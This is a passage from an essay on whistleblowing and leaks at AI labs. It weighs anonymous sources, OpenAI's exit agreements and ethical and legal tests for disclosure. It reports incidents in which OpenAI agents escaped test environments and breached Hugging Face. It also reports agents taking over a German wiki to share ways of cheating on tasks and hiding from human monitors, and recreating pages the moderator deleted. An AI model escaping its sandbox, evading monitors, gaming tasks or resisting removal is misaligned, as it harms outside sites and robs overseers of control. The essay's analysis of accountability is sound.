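Readers can't weigh the motives of an anonymous source. Someone who lost an argument over a budget may sincerely remember it as a betrayal. The accounts may also be one-sided, because employees who thought the team's allocation was reasonable had little reason to contact a reporter, and any source can mention the refused requests and leave out the approved ones.

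Nobody outside the newsroom can ask an anonymous source a follow-up question, but lawyers can question a witness in court. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, a former employee, Rosie Campbell, testified about the closure of the company's safety teams. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that commercial AI products also needed computing power, according to Piedmont Exedra. The site also reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that the superalignment team would close, months after OpenAI had dissolved it, a discrepancy of the kind a lawyer can clear up by asking the witness.

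The reported exchange about compute concerned the needs of AI development in general, not the superalignment team's share. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but that outcome does not show how many chips the team had.

Reporters can make up for some of this. Fortune had several sources, but the team had only about 25 members when it closed, and colleagues in so small a group would have heard about refused requests from one another. If six people repeated what the whole team believed, their accounts were not six independent observations. The sources' disagreement over timing is mildly reassuring because it suggests they had not agreed on a story beforehand. Fortune also had a named person, Leike, who confirmed part of the account, but it cited no budget records or written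 requests that had been refused.

It also gave OpenAI a chance to reply. The company's silence at the time proves nothing, but it later told senators that the promise had never been to the superalignment team alone, and did not claim that the team had received its share. The sources were therefore probably right that the team got little computing power, though this doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promise.

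### The exit agreements

The sources told Fortune that they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Contracts that Vox had exposed a few days earlier gave them reason to fear for their equity. Departing employees had to sign a separation agreement with a strict non-disparagement clause. If they later criticised OpenAI in public, or even acknowledged that the clause existed, the company could take back their vested equity. Employees had also been told that they would forfeit it if they refused to sign.

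Altman responded on X that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, was already correcting its exit paperwork, and would change the agreements of worried former employees. In messages in May and July 2024, the company told current and former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever they had signed. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, except those in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, NDTV reported.

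OpenAI is privately held, so its staff have often depended on company-arranged sales, called tender offers, to sell their shares. Schatz and his colleagues asked whether OpenAI would give up any power to exclude critics from these sales. OpenAI answered only that it had never cancelled vested equity, which did not address whether it could keep critics from selling shares they owned. Grassley also wrote to the company, concerned that its agreements might be stopping employees from making protected disclosures to regulators.

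Vox's story was much easier to check than Fortune's because it concerned the wording of a contract, which everyone who had left OpenAI on those terms had seen. It hardly mattered who had passed the wording to a reporter or why. Altman then admitted that the provision existed, but this didn't settle whether he had been unaware of it, as he claimed.

The agreements also help explain why other insiders' accounts were so vague. In June 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the "Right to Warn" signatories' allegations seemed thin because their contracts forbade them to say more. A lack of detail therefore may not mean that a source has nothing to tell.

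### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The New York Times first reported the two OpenAI employees' warnings about poor monitoring on 29 September 2026. The article, by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, also ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). House Democrats relied on the article when they wrote to Altman about the warnings, so their letter is not a second source.

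The reporters saw messages containing the warnings, so there is little doubt that the employees raised the alarm. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the story's opening paragraphs, which also describe the executives' answer about release dates but do not specify whether the reporters saw it in writing. The claim that OpenAI then added no security protocols comes from the workers, who "were not authorized to speak publicly". They had therefore blown the whistle internally and later leaked to the press.

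The Times also quoted outsiders by name, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) recounts in detail what they said. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. The company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, disparaged their efforts in a shared chat channel, according to a message the Times saw. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, said his team's report of a flaw exposing ChatGPT conversations made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. These accounts make it more believable that OpenAI was slow to act on warnings, but they concern software flaws, not the monitoring of models under test.

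OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company took all safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised that it needed to move faster. In 凤凰网's account of his reply, he did not deny that the employees had sent the warnings or that executives had answered as described.

Some of OpenAI's own disclosures also fit the employees' complaint. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, an article on OpenAI's technical report, that before the breach, the company had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. According to Constantin, OpenAI replayed the incident in October with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Spotting a known attack in a replay is easier than catching a new one as it happens, and the employees may not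 have been asking for such monitors. Still, 30 hours would have been plenty of time for someone to stop the test.

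## When breaking confidence is justified: the arguments tested

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring later described those warnings to The New York Times without permission. Whether they were right to do so is a separate question from whether the law protected them. Philosophers and judges have developed tests for such cases, mostly from examples unrelated to AI, such as unsafe cars, political pressure on prosecutors and corporate tax returns.

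### Preventing harm or avoiding complicity

The business ethicist Richard De George wrote about engineers and the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. Lee quotes his rule of thumb in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. Employees may go public about a product's safety if the product will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and, after getting no satisfactory response, they have exhausted the company's internal channels, including the board. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

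The test is hard to apply to AI labs because an insider can rarely show that a model *will* do serious harm, only that it might. The requirement to go to the board can also be risky for the employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a warning after he sent directors his security memo. Later versions of the test are less strict. TU Delft teaches engineers to use internal procedures as far as is reasonable, given the danger to others and their own safety. The version given by The Ethics Centre covers harm from a firm's "product or policy", which would include a decision to skip safety tests.

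In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis argued that theories like De George's do not match what whistleblowers do. He noted that whistleblowers often suffer ruinous consequences, which is more than an ordinary duty to prevent harm would demand. Some reveal wrongs that injure nobody, and many speak too late to prevent harm. The engineer Roger Boisjoly, for example, testified about the Challenger space shuttle after it had exploded, when he could no longer save the crew.

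Davis based the duty on complicity instead. He argued that voluntary members of an organisation should reveal what they learned through their work if they believe, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is committing a serious moral wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak out. They need not show that speaking out will prevent anything.

Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread both the theory and the cases. Complicity also comes in degrees, as *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* (2024) argues about officeholders in hierarchies. At a lab, a researcher who designed a technique that makes models harder to monitor is more complicit than a recruiter. A researcher who quietly resigns may stop contributing to the wrong, but the people at risk are no better informed. Davis explains why an insider might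 feel obliged to speak, but De George's concern with preventing harm is a better guide to what outsiders need to know.

### The European Court's criteria

The European Court of Human Rights considers several criteria and then weighs them together. It first set them out in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press office of Moldova's Prosecutor General, had given a newspaper letters suggesting that a senior politician was interfering in a case about police brutality. He lost his job, and the Court found a violation of his freedom of expression. Its criteria were:

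- whether the person had another effective channel
- the public interest in the information
- whether the information was authentic
- the damage to the employer
- whether the person acted in good faith
- the severity of the punishment

The Court refined these in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, gave a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. PwC dismissed him, and the Luxembourg courts fined him €1,000. By 12 votes to 5, the Grand Chamber held that his conviction violated his freedom of expression.

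The tax practices were legal and part of PwC's normal business, so complaining to managers would have been pointless, and the Court accepted that Halet could go straight to the media. It said the public interest is strongest when a disclosure reveals illegal conduct, weaker for conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and weaker still for a matter of public controversy. Many concerns about AI fall into the last two categories. The Court also widened the harm it weighs beyond the employer to include third parties and the public. Whistleblowers who turn out to be wrong can keep their protection if they checked the information as far as they could.

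Four dissenting judges objected that almost anything can start a public debate, and that such a vague criterion would undermine the trust on which employment contracts depend. Their complaint about vagueness is fair, because judges weighed Halet's disclosure years later with the full case record, while an employee may have to decide in a week. The ruling also concerned his criminal conviction, not PwC's decision to dismiss him, and the Court's judgments bind European states, so they do not bind companies in California.

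*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks the labs themselves to accept a similar rule, by not retaliating against staff who publicly share "risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". In return, it accepts that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Once there is an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, staff should use it first. Until then, they should remain free to go to the public. California now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, which is only part of that process.

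### The argument from accountability

The case for leaks as a form of accountability has four premises:

1. Labs impose risks on outsiders.
2. Outsiders need certain facts to respond to those risks.
3. Labs withhold some of those facts.
4. No approved channel will deliver them in time.

AI labs clearly impose risks on outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. In October 2026, Nolan reported that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". But car makers and drug companies also impose risks on strangers, and few people conclude that their engineers may publish internal files whenever they like. The usual remedy is a regulator that can demand the files. The risk therefore gives outsiders a claim to protection and information, but it justifies a leak only where official channels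 do not adequately provide them.

Outsiders often need only a few specific facts. In May 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents began turning DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, into a message board where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and hide from human monitors. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups, according to Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The moderator needed to know whose agents these were and whom to call, and details of the model's architecture would not have helped.

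OpenAI did not tell the public about the wiki until Reuters published that article on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the takeover weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

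OpenAI may have stayed silent for longer than the "weeks" Reuters reported. According to tbreak, the agents' activity dropped after visits to the wiki from OpenAI IP addresses on 21 June, nearly 11 weeks before the Reuters article. Nolan later wrote that the company had reportedly known for months. But the visits don't show when anyone senior understood what had happened, and OpenAI has not said when it found out.

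OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, confirms that no US law required the company to disclose them. That helps explain why OpenAI did not volunteer the information, but it is a poor excuse for refusing a direct question. Congressman Pat Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer when he and Greg Casar asked, after the Hugging Face breach, whether it knew of similar cases.

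Still, outsiders discovered the takeover without a leak. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents while searching the public internet for unauthorised activity. They could infer from visitor records that OpenAI employees had seen the site. The insiders confirmed that OpenAI knew and had kept quiet, so their leak was evidence about the company's honesty more than about the agents.

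Of the four arguments, the claim that no approved channel will deliver the facts in time is the weakest as a general rule. As Nolan noted, the EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to the AI Office, and two days to report the gravest. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety at OpenAI and Anthropic. An employee with relevant evidence could now take it to officials who were already investigating.

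However, those officials may keep what they learn to themselves, and an investigation in October could not help a moderator who was deleting pages in June. The claim is most convincing when the danger is urgent or when the public must act. Members of the European Parliament called for the AI Office to take urgent action instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves (Euronews, 2026), but they could do so only once the takeover was public.

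### Will the new auditors make leaks unnecessary?

In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

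A leak could be harder to defend as a last resort if the lab has an outside auditor, because an employee worried about missing safety tests could take the evidence to a specialist who already has access to the lab. But the five commitments Stan lists do not include letting staff speak to auditors in confidence or publishing the auditors' findings. If a lab can punish an employee for telling its auditor too much, that employee is in much the same position as Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

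Independence is another difficulty, because a company that hires its auditor can usually replace it. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion", which gave METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Bellaby (2018), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, argues that extending secrecy to the overseers of intelligence agencies only creates another layer of people whom the public cannot observe. The same could happen at a lab whose auditor signs a strict nondisclosure agreement.

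The accord changes little for now, because the auditors have not started work and cannot receive warnings. If they begin in 2027 with full access and confidential reporting, an employee with a less urgent concern, such as a broken promise about compute, should normally go to them before going to a newspaper. An employee who sees an imminent danger would have less reason to wait for an audit with no deadline.

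### The case against leaking

Opponents of leaks also argue from four main premises: employees freely promised secrecy, technical details can help thieves and attackers, one person may misjudge the harm, and labs will respond by giving fewer people access to information.

The promise of confidentiality deserves more weight than supporters of leaks sometimes give it. AI researchers are highly paid, have other job offers and know when they join that they will see secrets. Their colleagues share unfinished ideas because they trust one another to keep those ideas private. The best reply is that a promise between an employee and a company cannot cancel what either owes to outsiders, who never agreed to it. In *Halet v. Luxembourg*, the Court accepted that employees owe a duty of loyalty and discretion but held that it is not absolute. Consent is also weaker when a company adds terms later under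 threat of taking vested equity, as OpenAI did in its exit agreements. A confidentiality agreement signed on the first day is harder to dismiss, and it remains a good reason to disclose as little as possible.

Nobody can take back a leaked technique or a stolen copy of a model's weights, but most safety warnings don't need to reveal either. A source can say that agents took over a website without explaining how to build the agents. But this isn't possible when the warning is about the dangerous detail itself. No published evidence shows that any of the OpenAI disclosures discussed here helped a thief or an attacker, but the scale of any harm is unknown, since a rival that learned something useful would be unlikely to announce it.

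Suppose 20 employees know a secret that would do more harm than good if it came out, and each independently has a 5% chance of leaking it in the mistaken belief that this would do more good. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. As more people are able to act alone, the outcome depends increasingly on whoever makes the worst mistake, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

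Would-be leakers could partly remedy this by checking their judgement with others. If nobody leaked until at least three of the 20 had independently reached the same view, the chance of a mistaken leak would fall to about 8%. But real colleagues are not independent, because they hear the same arguments, and many own shares in the company, which may bias them towards silence. This rule would also block some justified leaks, especially when only two people know the secret. An outside expert could correct for a shared bias, but the law generally does not protect an employee who consults one without permission.

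Finally, a lab that fears leaks could plausibly share less with its safety staff and keep evaluators away, which could make future models less safe. The reply is that the lab chooses how to respond, and would be partly to blame if it punished everyone because someone exposed what it had concealed. But even if the lab is partly to blame, an employee weighing the consequences still has to consider what it is likely to do.

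The evidence on whether leaks make labs more open or more closed is mixed. In the month Reuters reported on the wiki, Anthropic said it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices, and six companies agreed to hire auditors. Weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over confidential information. None of this proves that leaks were the cause. Testing for a causal link would require comparing how much access safety staff and evaluators had before and after major leaks, and no lab has published the necessary records.

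### Four disclosures

The test results depend on what an employee discloses, to whom and in how much detail. The table applies to an employee who has honestly checked the facts.

| Disclosure | To a public authority | To the press, without sensitive detail | To the press, with sensitive detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unkept safety pledge | Justified, if the authority has a reason to act | Justified once managers have failed to answer | Not justified |
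| Concealed incident | Justified at once | Justified if nobody will warn those at risk in time | Not justified while attackers could use the details |
| Concern that depends on architecture | Justified, with the details needed to check it | Justified for the conclusion and test results, if internal warnings fail | Not justified |
| Method for breaking widely used cryptography | Justified through a secure channel, if the lab has hidden it | Justified only if officials and labs are hiding a serious danger | Not justified |

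An unkept pledge of compute for safety research is a weak case under De George's original test, because a shortage of compute is not a dangerous product. It fits better under Davis's account, which is based on complicity. Researchers on OpenAI's superalignment team may have made the company's promise more believable by working there, and could feel complicit if they knew it was false. A source could show the shortfall by disclosing the team's percentage share of compute, without revealing OpenAI's total capacity.

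When a lab conceals an incident, it may be better to tell the victim than a regulator or a newspaper. A private message to DseWiki's moderator could have helped stop the damage, though the law might not have protected the sender. If nobody warns the victims, there is a stronger case for telling the press that the incident happened, whom it affected and when the lab knew. De George's duty to go public is harder to establish once the incident is over, because publicity can then only prevent a repetition.

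Explaining a danger in a model's architecture can take less detail than proving it. OpenAI could announce that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor without explaining the model's design. But an expert may need the design to check whether the problem is as bad as an employee believes, or whether the lab could have avoided it. That is a reason to give the details to a public authority or an authorised evaluator, but not to publish them.

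Cryptography is the hardest case for a simple right to go public. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. De George's conditions set no limit on how much is disclosed, so taken literally they could permit an employee to publish everything once the board had refused to act. The European Court's approach handles this case better because it would count the harm to everyone who relies on the cryptography.

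Disclosure is sometimes right even in this field. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on two algorithms in detail, and those attacks affected no system in use. The December findings, however, concern cryptography that people depend on now and need time to replace.

An insider could still have something worth disclosing. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. However, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency on 2 December called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while its joint statement with two other agencies reported no immediate and widespread threat. The statements may be compatible, but outsiders cannot check. If an employee had solid evidence that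 the public reassurance was false, and neither the labs nor officials would correct it, the employee could be justified in telling Congress and then the press, without revealing any part of the method.

Naming the affected algorithm would be riskier. It would help banks and hospitals decide which systems to replace first, but attackers would also learn where to look, and they now have capable AI models to help them. An employee would need good reason to think that defenders could move faster than attackers, and one person inside a lab is poorly placed to judge that alone.
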